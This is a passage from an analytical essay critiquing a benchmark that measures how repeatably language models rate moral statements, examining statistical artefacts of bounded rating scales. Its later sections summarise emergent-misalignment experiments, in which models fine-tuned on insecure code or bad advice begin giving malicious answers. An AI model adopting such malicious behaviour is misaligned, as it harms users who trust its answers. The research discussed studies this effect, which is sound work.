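Some of a model's repeatability comes from training. Costa and colleagues suggest that post-training makes ratings robust. This fits a good deal of evidence that post-training concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers, but that evidence comes from tasks that don't involve moral values.

Ansari had fifteen models choose random whole numbers from ranges as wide as 1 to 100, both before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Ansari measured how uneven their choices were by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make every number equally likely. All fifteen models chose less evenly after tuning. For numbers from 1 to 30, the distance for Google's Gemma 3 4B rose from 0.135 to 0.966, almost the highest value possible. When Ansari started the tuned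 model's reply with "Answer:", the model chose 17 with a probability that rounds to 1.000.

If that model were asked repeatedly under those conditions, its R for choosing 17 would be practically infinite, but few people would conclude that 17 is one of its stable values. The prompt asks for a random number, so ideal responses would be spread evenly across the possible numbers, and the model's consistency is a failure to follow the instruction.

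The concentration builds up during training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested OLMo-2, whose developers have released every training stage, and measured how far its choices were from the probabilities it was supposed to reproduce. The distance was 0.236 after pre-training, 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Further pre-training on other text did not have this effect, so the increase is probably not due to additional training alone.

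A model that concentrates its probability on one option has not necessarily chosen a better one. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports the entropy of models' answers to multiple-choice questions, which is zero when all the probability is on one option and rises as the model spreads it out. Instruction tuning lowered entropy for every model on every test but did not consistently improve accuracy. It lowered the entropy of a Qwen model from 0.430 to 0.131 on a test of general knowledge, and that of a Mistral model from 0.736 to 0.268 on a test of common sense.

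These results make post-training a more plausible cause of high R and weaken the case for reading high R as moral firmness. A training process that makes a model decisive about random numbers and quiz answers could make it decisive about moral ratings as a side effect. However, Ansari's models are small enough to run on a desktop computer, and choosing a random number differs from rating a moral statement. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the benchmark models neutral items, with no reason to prefer one rating, and checking whether the spread on those items predicts the spread on the moral ones.

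### Refusals, retries and missing personas

Researchers need a number from every reply to calculate a spread, but models do not always give one. Costa and colleagues first looked for a whole number from 0 to 5 at the start of the reply. If they found none, they repeated the request up to four times and accepted a number that came later in the text. Most of the failed replies opened with something like "As a …" and gave a rating later. In a few cells, the model gave no rating in response to any of the ten original requests or the forty retries.

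Retrying changes what R measures, because the calculation includes only the ratings the model gives and leaves out its refusals. A model that declined to rate a statement half the time and otherwise said 4 would usually end up with ten 4s and a spread of zero. Someone interested in whether the model has a settled response to the statement would probably treat the refusals as evidence that it doesn't. Retries can also mix two kinds of rating in one cell, since a number the model gives after a paragraph in character may differ from one it gives immediately.

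Gemini 2.5 Flash had 1,924 failed rows out of 30,000, or about 6%, while DeepSeek V3 had seven. Even a small number of failures could matter for a very repeatable model. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 344 failed rows, and about 100 one-point departures from its usual answers would produce its entire measured spread. If the researchers had counted each failure as a departure from the usual answer, Haiku's R would be several times lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 24 failed rows, would change much less, so the two models' R values would no longer be similar.

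Ansari's method handles this better because it reports the probability of a valid answer separately from how the model divides that probability among the numbers. For the range from 1 to 30, the tuned models that Ansari kept in the analysis gave a bare valid number with probabilities from 0.21 to almost 1. Two models with the same spread can therefore differ greatly in how often they give a valid answer.

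Missing cells also affect susceptibility, because Costa and colleagues need a complete set of thirty items for each persona. An earlier version of the study excluded nine personas for every model. They included a hardcore Galatasaray football fan, who had the highest average of any persona on In-group/Loyalty, and a skeptical statistician, who had the lowest on Harm/Care, In-group/Loyalty and Purity/Sanctity. Removing such extreme personas tends to lower S. The current version drops personas separately for each model, which keeps more data, but two models' S values may then be calculated from different sets of personas.

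Two descriptions, one of a researcher who studies moose populations and one of a curriculum developer for language courses, accounted for 96 and 92 failures across three models from two companies. Costa and colleagues could see nothing in either description that would lead a model not to follow the instruction.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered without a persona, its averages on Harm/Care, In-group/Loyalty and Authority/Respect were all 2.00, with a standard error of 0.00. Every other model averaged at least 3.5 on Harm/Care. The study does not explain this result, and it does not report how many valid ratings went into each average or whether Claude gave every item the same number. Without that information, these figures are not evidence that Claude's concern about harm is unusually low and unusually firm.

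## How the rating scale itself changes the score

Ratings on the moral questionnaire run from 0 to 5, so how much a model's ratings can vary depends on how close their average is to either end of the scale. Ten ratings that average 5 must all be 5, with a standard deviation of zero, while ten that average 2.5 could be five 0s and five 5s. The robustness index R and the susceptibility index S are both calculated from standard deviations, so part of each score may reflect where a model's answers fall on the scale.

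### How the average limits the spread

For any rating y between 0 and 5, the product y(5 − y) is zero or more, so y² is at most 5y. The mean of the squared ratings is therefore at most 5m, where m is the mean rating. The variance is the mean of the squares minus m², which gives

variance ≤ m(5 − m)

Ratings reach this limit only when every one of them is 0 or 5. The largest possible standard deviation is 2.5 at a mean of 2.5, 2.0 at a mean of 4, and 0.7 at a mean of 4.9. (Dividing by 9 instead of 10, as the benchmark does, raises these figures by about 5%.)

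Whole-number ratings also limit how small the spread can be for a given mean. If the mean lies a fraction f of the way from one whole number to the next, the variance is at least f(1 − f), and it equals that when every rating is one of the two neighbouring numbers. The tour guide's nine 4s and one 5 are therefore the least variable ten ratings that can average 4.1. Ten ratings that average 3.5 must have a sample standard deviation of at least 0.53. A model whose position lies steadily between "slightly agree" and "moderately agree" can't express it with a single whole number. It can round the same way every time, which gives a spread of zero, or split its replies about evenly between the two numbers, which gives a spread of about 0.53. Part of the measured spread therefore depends on how the model rounds.

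The upper limit on spread rarely matters directly within a cell. DeepSeek V3 has a mean within-cell spread of 0.17 on Fairness/Reciprocity, while the limit at an average of 4.5 would be 1.5. Ratings near an end of the scale still vary less because they have fewer neighbours. A model whose most likely rating is 5 has one neighbouring rating, compared with two if its most likely rating is 3. If each neighbour is equally unlikely relative to the most likely rating, the model gives a neighbouring rating nearly twice as often around 3 as around 5.

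The results of Costa and colleagues fit this pattern. Without a persona, the models' ratings average 4.41 on Fairness/Reciprocity, the highest of the five foundations. Thirteen of the fifteen models have a higher R on that foundation than overall, and all fifteen have a lower S. But having one neighbouring rating instead of two can explain at most a twofold difference in R, and DeepSeek V3 has an R of 5.8 on Fairness/Reciprocity and 2.2 on Purity/Sanctity. The rest of that difference could come from firmer views about fairness or from larger slips on purity.

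### Dividing by the largest possible spread

Psychologists have the same problem in studies where people rate their mood several times a day. Someone who is rarely sad gives many sadness ratings near 0, so those ratings can't vary much. *Neuroticism may not reflect emotional variability* (Kalokerinos et al., 2020) argued that this could create a false link between neuroticism and changeable emotions, because neurotic people report more negative emotion on average, which gives their ratings more room to vary.

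One common correction is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. It suits quantities with a lower bound and no upper bound, such as income. On a 0-to-5 scale, the result depends on which end is labeled 0. Nine 5s and one 4 have a coefficient of 0.06. If researchers numbered the scale in the opposite direction, those answers would become nine 0s and one 1, with a coefficient of 3.2.

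Burdon (2017), in *Coefficients of Variation in Variables with Bounded Scales*, suggested a denominator that treats both ends alike: the square root of the product of the mean's distances from the two bounds. On the moral questionnaire that is √[m(5 − m)], the limit derived above. Mestdagh, Pe and colleagues (2018), in *Sidelining the Mean*, use the exact maximum for the number of ratings collected. Their relative variability index, applied to the standard deviation, is

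relative SD = SD / (largest SD possible with the same mean and number of ratings)

It runs from 0, for no variation, to 1, for as much variation as the mean allows.

In the supplement to *Sidelining the Mean*, Mestdagh (2017) shows how to find the maximum variance for a given mean. Suppose two ratings both lie strictly between 0 and 5. Moving the higher one up and the lower one down by the same amount increases the variance without changing the mean. Repeating this until no further move is possible leaves at most one rating between the ends of the scale.

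On a scale from 0 to 5, nine 3s and one 2 have a standard deviation of 0.316 and add up to 29. The most variable ten ratings with that total are five 5s, one 4 and four 0s, with a standard deviation of 2.51. The relative value is the observed standard deviation divided by this maximum, or 0.126. Nine 5s and one 4 also have a standard deviation of 0.316, but their relative value is 1.0 because no other ten ratings add up to 49. For ten 5s, the observed and maximum standard deviations are both zero, so the relative value is 0/0, which is undefined.

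In several large datasets, the correction weakens the relationship between the mean and the measure of variability. Mestdagh and colleagues analyzed 17 million attractiveness ratings from 135,359 users of a dating site. A user's mean rating had a correlation of −0.52 with the standard deviation and −0.25 with the relative index. In data from a smartphone app that asked people which positive emotions they were feeling, the correlation fell from 0.66 to 0.08.

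Accounting for the mean rating can change a study's conclusion. In a study of 34 patients with borderline personality disorder and 30 healthy people, the patients' ratings of depressed feelings had clearly larger standard deviations. When Mestdagh and colleagues used the relative index and controlled for the mean, they found no evidence of a difference in variability (p = 0.73). The patients' higher average level of depressed feelings could account for their larger spread.

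The index's weakness near the ends of the scale is more serious for repeated ratings from a language model. Nine 5s and one 4 score 1.0, the value for maximum instability, although the model gave the same answer nine times out of ten. No other ten whole numbers on this scale add up to 49, so these ratings are both the most and the least variable possible at that mean, and the index can't distinguish a steady model from an unsteady one there.

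The relative value also depends on the number of ratings. It is 1.0 for nine 5s and one 4, but 0.43 for ninety 5s and ten 4s, because a hundred ratings can include two 0s and still average 4.9, while ten ratings with that average can't include any. The number of ratings has little effect in the middle of the scale, where the relative value is 0.126 for nine 3s and one 2 and 0.122 for ninety 3s and ten 2s.

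Exact token probabilities would avoid this dependence on sample size, but they show a deeper problem. Suppose a model answers 5 with probability 1 − q and 4 with probability q. Its variance is q(1 − q) and the largest possible variance is q(5 − q), so

relative SD = √[(1 − q) / (5 − q)]

If a model gives a 5 except for occasional slips, its score approaches 0.45 instead of zero as the slips become rarer. With one slip in a million replies, it would score 0.45, while a model that gives a 3 every time except for a single 2 in a million replies would score 0.0004.

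Mestdagh and colleagues acknowledge that the index magnifies errors near the bounds. They recommend weighting each value by the square of the largest possible standard deviation, which would give nine 5s and one 4 about a sixty-third of the weight of nine 3s and one 2. They also drop cases whose mean lies exactly at a bound. In one of their mood studies, that removed one or two of 95 participants for a typical question. In a robustness benchmark, it would remove every cell in which the model gave the top or bottom rating all ten times. GPT-4o Mini without a persona averaged 5.00 on Harm/Care with no variation, so the index would have no data for it on that foundation.

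Psychologists disagree about whether to use this correction even for people. *Neuroticism is Associated With Greater Affective Variability at High Levels* (Wenzel, Ringwald and colleagues, 2024) advises against it, citing earlier work in which the link between mean and spread remained in about half of the datasets after the correction and reversed in about a third. Wenzel and colleagues also object that the correction can turn tiny spreads near a bound into very large values, with no theoretical reason for giving them so much weight. Mestdagh and colleagues do offer the intuition that, on a scale from 0 to 100, alternating between 0 and 1 seems a bigger change than alternating between 50 and 51. That may be true of moods, but it is less convincing for a model that wavers between "strongly agree" and "moderately agree".

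The choice of correction has affected what psychologists conclude about neuroticism. According to Wenzel and colleagues, its average correlation with variability in negative emotion fell from 0.28 to 0.05 when Kalokerinos and colleagues switched to the relative index. A later paper, announced by Leipzig University (2023), did find increased variability. In *Estimating the reliability and stability of emotional variability*, Schmukle, Buecker and colleagues (2025) used a censored model, which treats a rating at the end of the scale as "this much or more". This model can estimate an underlying spread beyond the end of the scale, but ten 5s alone don't show how large that spread is, so the estimate then has to rely on assumptions or on other cells.

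For language models, a simpler remedy is to compare only cells where the models have the same most common rating. If Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings vary less than DeepSeek V3's in cells where both usually answer 4, their positions on the scale cannot explain the difference.

### Models that use less of the scale

Mestdagh and colleagues assume that everyone uses the whole scale, but they doubt whether researchers can fully separate a person's variability from the part of the scale they are willing to use. *Assessing Validity and Bias of Within-Person Variability in Affect and Personality* cites recent research suggesting that response habits may bias people's repeated ratings. A language model could also have such a habit, such as avoiding 0 and 5.

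The simplest case is a model that shrinks all its ratings toward one point. Instead of a rating y, it gives a + c(y − a), where a is that point and c is between 0 and 1. This multiplies every difference between two ratings by c. The mean within-cell spread is therefore multiplied by c, so R is divided by c, and S is multiplied by c. If c is one half, the model appears twice as robust and half as susceptible, although only its use of the scale has changed.

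The product R × S stays the same. R is one divided by the mean within-cell spread, so the product equals S divided by that spread. It measures the differences between personas in units of the variation between repetitions.

Real models have to answer in whole numbers, so a one-point change in a rating can't shrink to half a point. The average spread can still fall by about half, because fewer cells lie close enough to the boundary between two ratings for the answer to vary. This happens only if a model's cells are distributed fairly evenly between those boundaries, so the product is approximately constant at best.

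The table gives the product for six of the benchmark's models, calculated from the values that Costa and colleagues report.

| Model | R | S | R × S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.751 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.9 | 0.663 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 12.3 | 0.723 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 11.3 | 0.827 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 1.043 | 10.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.698 | 2.3 |

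Uniform shrinking cannot explain the gap in R between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3. Shrinking alone would raise DeepSeek's R to Claude's level only if DeepSeek's answers covered a thirty-third of their present range. Its S would then fall to about 0.02, while Claude's is 0.751. The product of R and S differs between the two models by a factor of 35, slightly more than R does.

Scale use could affect the middle of the ranking. The four models from GPT-4o Mini to Gemini 2.5 Flash rank fifth to eighth on R, but their order reverses on R × S. GPT-4o Mini has the lowest S in the benchmark and Gemini 2.5 Flash the highest, so GPT-4o Mini may look more repeatable partly because it uses less of the scale. The reversal is not firmly established, because the R × S values of these two models differ by a little under twice the standard error of the difference, assuming the errors in R and S are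 independent.

The product R × S does not correct for uneven use of the scale. Suppose a model gives nine 2s and one 3 when playing one persona, and nine 4s and one 5 when playing another. The mean within-cell spread is 0.316, the means of 2.1 and 4.1 have a standard deviation of 1, and R × S is about 3.2. If the model avoids 5 and answers 4 instead, the second persona's spread disappears while its mean falls only to 4.0, so R × S rises to 6.0.

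The product R × S also rises when a model plays its personas more strongly. Gemini 2.5 Flash may have a high S because it spreads its answers over more of the scale on every question, or because it infers larger moral differences from the persona descriptions. In the first case, dividing by S's share of the spread would be a fair correction. In the second, the model would appear more stable on R × S because it exaggerates its characters. Like R, R × S also depends heavily on temperature, so the figures of 81 and 2.3 apply only to the benchmark's setting of 0.1.

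### The model that always answers 3

If a model answers 3 to everything, R is infinite and S is zero, so R × S is undefined. Its relative standard deviation is zero in every cell, which counts as perfect stability. A DeepSeek model gave nearly constant answers after fine-tuning, and some models have given the same number to every item of a questionnaire.

If a model gives the same rating in nearly every reply, a few different replies are enough to give it an ordinary-looking score. Suppose a model ignores both the persona and the statement, and answers 3 in 99% of replies and 4 in the rest. With ten repetitions per cell, its R would be about 33, which would put it third in the benchmark, behind the two Claude models. Its S would be about 0.03, because the 4s would fall by chance on some personas and not on others. All fifteen models in the benchmark have an S above 0.66, so none is ignoring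 the personas in this way.

S can be high even when a model's ratings depend only on the persona and not on the item. For example, a model might rate every one of the thirty items 4 as a religious character and 2 as a skeptic. If half the personas were of each kind, S would be 1.0 and R would be infinite. Researchers could detect this by also calculating how much a persona's mean ratings vary across items, which here would be zero. A low value would be a reason to look at the answers, but not proof that the model ignores the items, since a character might care about all five foundations equally.

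Statistics that compare two sittings can instead make a nearly constant model look unreliable. The formula for unweighted kappa is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If all thirty answers in both sittings are 3, this gives 0/0, and the correlation between the sittings is undefined too.

Now suppose the model rates one item 4 and the rest 3 in each sitting, but the 4 falls on a different item each time. The sittings agree on 28 of 30 items, or 93.3%. Chance agreement is 93.6% because nearly all the ratings are 3s, so kappa is −0.03. If both 4s fell on the same item, kappa would be 1. The correlation equals kappa in both cases. Weighted kappa does too, because the answers include only two neighbouring ratings. Moving a single 4 can therefore change the measured reliability from no better than chance to perfect.

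A model can therefore get a negative kappa even if it contradicted itself rarely and only slightly. To interpret the negative values that Bodroža and colleagues found for GPT-4, we would need to know how much its answers varied within each sitting.

### Other measures of spread

Several other statistics describe the replies in one cell. The simplest is the share of replies that give the most common rating. Entropy also depends on how the remaining replies are divided, and it equals 1 bit when the replies split evenly between two ratings. Neither measure depends on the distance between ratings.

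An ordinal measure uses the order of the ratings. A scale from 0 to 5 can be cut in two at five places, such as between 2 and 3. If F is the share of replies below a cut, the measure is the average of F(1 − F) over the five cuts, multiplied by four. It is 0 when all replies agree and 1 when half are 0 and half are 5. The table applies each measure to six sets of ten replies.

| Ten replies | SD | Relative SD | Most common rating | Entropy (bits) | Ordinal spread |
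|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine 3s, one 2 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 90% | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Nine 5s, one 4 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 90% | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Nine 5s, one 0 | 1.58 | 1.00 | 90% | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Five 3s, five 4s | 0.53 | 0.22 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Five 0s, five 5s | 2.64 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ten 5s | 0 | undefined | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Entropy and the share of the most common rating don't depend on how far apart the ratings are. A slip from "strongly agree" to "moderately agree" therefore counts the same as a reversal to "strongly disagree", and an even split between two neighbouring ratings scores the same as an even split between two opposite ones. The standard deviation and the ordinal measure separate these cases, but they can rank sets of ratings differently from entropy. For example, nine 5s and one 0 have a larger standard deviation than five 3s and five 4s, but a lower entropy. Which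 set is less stable depends on whether rare reversals or frequent small changes matter more for what is being studied.

Mestdagh and colleagues also provide relative versions of the range and the interquartile range. The relative range has the same weakness near the ends of the scale as the relative standard deviation, and scores nine 5s and one 4 as 1.0. The interquartile range compares the third-lowest of ten ratings with the eighth-lowest, so it is zero whenever only one rating in a cell differs from the rest. Most of the variation in the benchmark could disappear under that measure.

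In mood research, *Variability in negative affect is an important feature of neuroticism* introduced a count of episodes of negative emotion as an alternative to the relative standard deviation. A comparable measure for language models would be the share of cells in which all ten ratings are identical. This share is easy to understand and works at the ends of the scale, but it depends on the number of repetitions, because a model that occasionally gives a different rating is more likely to do so at least once in a hundred replies than in ten.

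No measure of the spread within a cell can identify a model that gives nearly every item the same rating. A histogram of the model's ratings across all cells would at least show this pattern. A histogram for each cell would also show whether departures from the usual rating were small or large and whether they were concentrated on a few items. These histograms would require six counts for each of 3,000 cells, which is too much for a printed table but easy to publish as a file. Costa and colleagues have released their raw outputs, so others can calculate these measures for the models in that study.

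### Are the steps of the scale equal?

The standard deviation treats every one-point step as the same size. On the agreement items of the moral questionnaire, the step from 2 to 3 goes from "slightly disagree" to "slightly agree", which changes the side the model takes, while the step from 4 to 5 only strengthens an agreement. On the relevance items, the step from 2 to 3 goes from "slightly relevant" to "somewhat relevant". R gives all of these steps the same weight, and so does the ordinal measure above, because it counts each cut equally. Before rescaling, the sum of F(1 − F) over the cuts is half the average distance in points between two replies drawn at random with replacement.

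To test how evenly people space the numbers on a rating scale, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, asked people in the United States and Britain to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. Participants then placed a slider for each number on a line so that the distances matched how they had understood the scale. The researchers measured unevenness by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps by its largest possible value, as the relative variability index does. The result ranges from 0, when all steps are equal, to 1, when a single step covers the whole scale. The average was 0.174 among the 883 people who passed the checks, compared with about 0.3 for sliders in random positions.

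An unevenness of 0.17 is a mild departure from equal steps, but it can matter when ratings spread over only one or two points. On the six-point moral scale, steps of 1.3, 0.8, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.5 would have this unevenness, and a slip between 4 and 5 would count two and a half times as much as a slip between 2 and 3. If every model's steps lay between 0.6 and 1.5, uneven spacing could change the ratio between two models' R values by at most a factor of 2.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would still be at least thirteen times as robust as DeepSeek V3, but GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash could easily swap ranks.

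Kaiser and Lepinteur found a similar pattern when they recalculated published results under other spacings. The direction of an effect usually stayed the same, although plausible spacings could reverse about a quarter of the results in the wellbeing literature. The relative sizes of effects were much less robust. By the same logic, a large difference in R is better evidence of which model varies less than of how many times less it varies.

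Those figures come from people rating their own lives, and a language model may space the labels differently. Kaiser and Lepinteur also asked people to rate how tall they were from 0 to 10, then asked for their actual height. The average height of the people who chose each rating showed how far apart the ratings were. Researchers could easily adapt this method by giving a model descriptions of people with known heights and asking it to rate how tall each one is from 0 to 5. The answers would show how evenly the model spaces its ratings and whether it avoids the ends of the scale, on a question unrelated to its values. To apply the result to moral items, researchers would have to assume that the model uses the scale in the same way for both.

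## Evidence from fine-tuning experiments

The fifteen benchmark models differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't show what raises or lowers R. Measuring one model before and after a change gives better evidence. Costa and Vicente did this in their follow-up study, using a kind of training that often disturbs a model's behaviour well beyond the training topic.

When developers fine-tune a language model on narrow harmful data, such as code with undisclosed security flaws, the model may start giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

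### Three versions of each model

The revised study covers GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two models from Alibaba, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B. The "base" version of each is the developer's post-trained model before the experiment. The researchers fine-tuned a second version on insecure code and a third on matched secure code, using datasets from Betley and colleagues, who first demonstrated emergent misalignment. The secure-code version is the control, because any change that also appears in it can't be due to the harmful content of the data.

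Costa and Vicente checked that the training had worked by asking each version eight open-ended questions, thirty times each, and having GPT-4o score the answers for alignment from 0 to 100. Training on insecure code lowered the score from 93 to 42 for GPT-4.1, from 93 to 68 for GPT-4o, from 93 to 61 for Qwen3 and from 89 to 54 for Qwen3.5. Training on secure code, the control, left both GPT models at 94 or above but lowered Qwen3 to 82 and Qwen3.5 to 84. An earlier version of the study also scored coherence, and Qwen3 fell from 99 to 46 after secure code and to 51 after insecure code, so its control version was already damaged.

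Every version then answered the moral questionnaire under the benchmark's protocol.

### Answers move to the ends of the scale

After insecure tuning, all four models gave more 0s and 5s. GPT-4o's share of 0s and 5s rose from 19% to 73%, compared with 48% after secure tuning.

Costa and Vicente measured the size of these shifts with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ P(r) log₂[P(r) / Q(r)]

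where P(r) and Q(r) are the shares of rating r in the two sets of answers being compared. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The average was 2.03 bits from base to insecure versions, 0.57 from base to secure versions, and 0.19 among the base models themselves. The study describes the first figure as about 10.7 times the last. But the last one includes each base model's comparison with itself, which is always zero. Without those four zeros it would be about 0.25 bits, and the ratio would be about 8.

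The susceptibility index S rose by an average of 70% after insecure tuning, with increases ranging from 37% for GPT-4.1 to 112% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's S reached 1.68, about the value it would have if half the personas averaged about 0.8 on every item and the other half averaged about 4.2.

The researchers interpret this as part of "persona-model collapse", in which the model gets worse at representing different characters and keeping them apart. A rise in S is a slightly odd sign of such a collapse, since a model that confused its characters might be expected to give similar answers for all of them. They attribute the rise to the characters becoming cruder, so that the model still separates them, but into all-or-nothing positions.

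Whether that amounts to collapse depends on which personas end up at which end of the scale. If the insecure GPT-4o gives 5s to the personas that the base model rated slightly above the middle and 0s to those it rated slightly below, fine-tuning has exaggerated the base model's distinctions. If the order of the personas is scrambled, those distinctions have been lost. S can't separate the two cases because it depends only on how far apart the personas' means are, and the KL divergence ignores the personas. Correlating the personas' mean ratings before and after tuning would distinguish them, and the study's data are public.

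### Harmless training also lowers R

The robustness index R fell by 75% on average after insecure tuning and by 60% after secure tuning, so most of the loss occurs without harmful data. In every model family, the drop was larger after insecure tuning, by 10.7 to 25.7 percentage points.

The control result is harder to reconcile with the view that R measures the firmness of a model's values. Fine-tuning on secure code reduced GPT-4.1's R from 14.5 to 6.7 but did not change its alignment score. Either the training halved the firmness of the model's values without affecting its open-ended answers, or R responds to something else.

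One possible explanation for GPT-4.1's fall in R is that a low temperature magnifies small changes in the logits. If the model had the same logit gap between two neighbouring ratings in every cell, that gap would have to shrink from 0.53 to 0.38 to produce the fall. At a temperature of 1, the same change would lower R only from 2.07 to 2.04.

Similar widening appears after training on a subject unrelated to code or harm. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) compared a base model with two fine-tuned versions, called "coastal" and "southern", on nine political questions with numerical answers. The base model put over 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions. Both fine-tuned versions spread their probability more widely, with similar distributions. Some of the new answers were also unstable. When asked to elaborate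 on its rating of 1 out of 9 for gay marriage, the southern version replied, "My response should have been a 9."

The loss of repeatability is also uneven across the moral foundations. In the earlier version's figures, fine-tuning on secure code raised GPT-4.1's R on Harm/Care from 14.8 to 43.1 and lowered it on Purity/Sanctity from 13.0 to 4.0. Nothing in a set of secure programs gives a reason to expect the model to become firmer about harm and less firm about purity. A simpler explanation for the Harm/Care increase is that ratings moved toward the top of the scale, where they have little room to vary. Without a persona, GPT-4.1's Harm/Care average rose from 4.25 to 4.88. With personas, its S on that foundation fell from 0.60 to 0.16, which means the personas' ratings moved closer together, probably near 5.

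### Other harmful data and a personality test

Fine-tuning on insecure code can leave a model incoherent as well as misaligned. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* introduced three datasets that cause less incoherence, containing bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports. Small models fine-tuned on them gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 69% in earlier work.

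Costa and Vicente used all three on Qwen3.5 and the smaller Qwen3.6-35B, with good medical advice as the control and gentler training settings than before. The effects were much smaller. The harmful datasets raised S by 4% to 16%, and several of those increases were small relative to their standard errors. Good medical advice lowered S by 2% in one model and 13% in the other. R fell by 38% to 47% after harmful advice and by 26% after good advice.

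Within each of these two models, S rose more after fine-tuning on datasets that lowered alignment more, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.96, each based on four data points. In the main experiment, the pattern between model families is closer to the reverse. GPT-4o lost the least alignment and had the largest rise in S, while GPT-4.1 lost the most and had the smallest. S might therefore help to compare fine-tuned versions of one model, but the same rise in S doesn't indicate the same amount of misalignment in different models.

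The researchers also gave the three versions of GPT-4o the Big Five Inventory, a personality questionnaire with 44 items rated from 1 to 5, using the same personas. S rose by 88% after insecure code and by 1% after secure code, while R fell by 77% after insecure code and by 57% after secure code. The share of ratings at either end of the scale rose from 30% to 60% after insecure code and fell slightly to 27% after secure code. The main pattern therefore doesn't depend on moral questions. The secure version's R fell even though it separated the personas about as much as before. Wider use of the scale can't explain that fall, because the secure version used the ends of the scale no more than before.

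### Did the models lose general ability?

A model that had become worse at everything might also give erratic ratings. Costa and Vicente checked for such a decline with 228 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, asking each question ten times without a persona. No family showed a statistically detectable loss of accuracy after insecure tuning. GPT-4o and Qwen3 scored about 2.3 percentage points lower, and the test had too few questions to rule out a real loss of that size.

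Models mostly gave the same answer when asked an MMLU question repeatedly, but GPT-4o and Qwen3 did so less often after both kinds of tuning. Some of the loss of repeatability in those two models therefore also appears on factual questions, which don't require playing a character or expressing a value.

The second control was a lookup task. The prompt listed the letters A to F with the digits 0 to 5 in shuffled order, and the model had to return the digit for one letter, under the same answering instruction as the moral questionnaire. All three versions of GPT-4o answered correctly 300 times out of 300, so the insecure version had not stopped following the instruction. On the moral questionnaire, the earlier version of the study recorded about one failed attempt for every two ratings from the insecure GPT-4o and almost none from the other two, so the difficulty was specific to that task.

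A lookup has one correct answer, though, and that answer's logit is presumably much higher than the rest. Fine-tuning could narrow every gap between logits a little, enough to make close judgements erratic, and the lookup results would still be perfect. A better test would use uncertain judgements unrelated to character, such as rating how heavy an object is from 0 to 5. If the insecure version's weight ratings were also erratic, its erratic moral ratings would need no explanation specific to morality.

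### Larger slips or more frequent ones

R can fall because a model changes its answer more often or because each change is larger. Nine 5s and one 0 have five times the standard deviation of nine 5s and one 4, although one reply in ten differs in both cases. R will therefore tend to fall when a model's ratings move to the ends of the scale, even if its answers vary no more often.

When repeated ratings differed, they differed by more after insecure tuning than after secure tuning. Among cells whose ten ratings were not all the same, 67% to 71% spanned a single point after secure tuning, depending on the family. After insecure tuning, 49% to 74% spanned two points or more. For GPT-4o, ratings within a cell differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cells after insecure tuning, in two after secure tuning, and in none before fine-tuning.

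A rough calculation for GPT-4o suggests that the number of changing cells also rose. If each changing cell contains one slip, and cells spanning more than one point average 2 points after secure tuning and 2.5 after insecure tuning, then GPT-4o's R values imply that about 43% of cells changed after secure tuning and between 49% and 60% after insecure tuning. On those assumptions, larger slips account for roughly half or more of the extra spread. Counting the unanimous cells in the public data would be better than relying on this estimate.

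The product R × S is another check, because it stays roughly constant when a model merely stretches all its ratings. The table shows each quantity as a multiple of its base value, calculated from the published figures for the personality inventory and for the three families that appear in both versions of the study.

| Model and questionnaire | Tuning | S | R | R × S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, personality | Secure | 1.01 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
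| GPT-4o, personality | Insecure | 1.88 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, moral | Secure | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o, moral | Insecure | 2.12 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1, moral | Secure | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4.1, moral | Insecure | 1.37 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3, moral | Secure | 1.02 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3, moral | Insecure | 1.61 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

On the personality inventory, R × S falls to about 0.43 of its base value after fine-tuning on either secure or insecure code. Insecure code reduces R more, but the wider spread between personas offsets this almost exactly. On the moral questionnaire, both GPT models keep more of their R × S after insecure code than after secure code. Only Qwen3 loses more after insecure code, and its two fine-tuned versions differ by a little over twice the standard error, if the errors are independent. The standard errors don't include variation between training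 runs on the same data.

The results from the milder datasets support the researchers' claim better. In the model whose S fell by only 2% after fine-tuning on good medical advice, every harmful dataset left R × S at or below the control's level, however we pair the published ranges. In the other model, the ranges are too wide to show whether R × S ended up above the control's level.

Costa and Vicente conclude that harmless tuning mostly makes an answer vary around a stable value, while harmful tuning more often changes which answer the model gives. That is a fair description of the ratings. They also point out that polarised answers could be perfectly repeatable, so polarisation doesn't lower R by itself. And someone talking to a character that strongly agrees one minute and disagrees the next has a reason to call it inconsistent, regardless of how tuning changed the model's use of the scale.

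Once we allow for the wider separation between personas, the insecure versions of the GPT models are no less consistent than the secure ones. The results therefore don't support counting polarisation and lost consistency as independent signs of collapse, at least for these models.

### Changes inside the model

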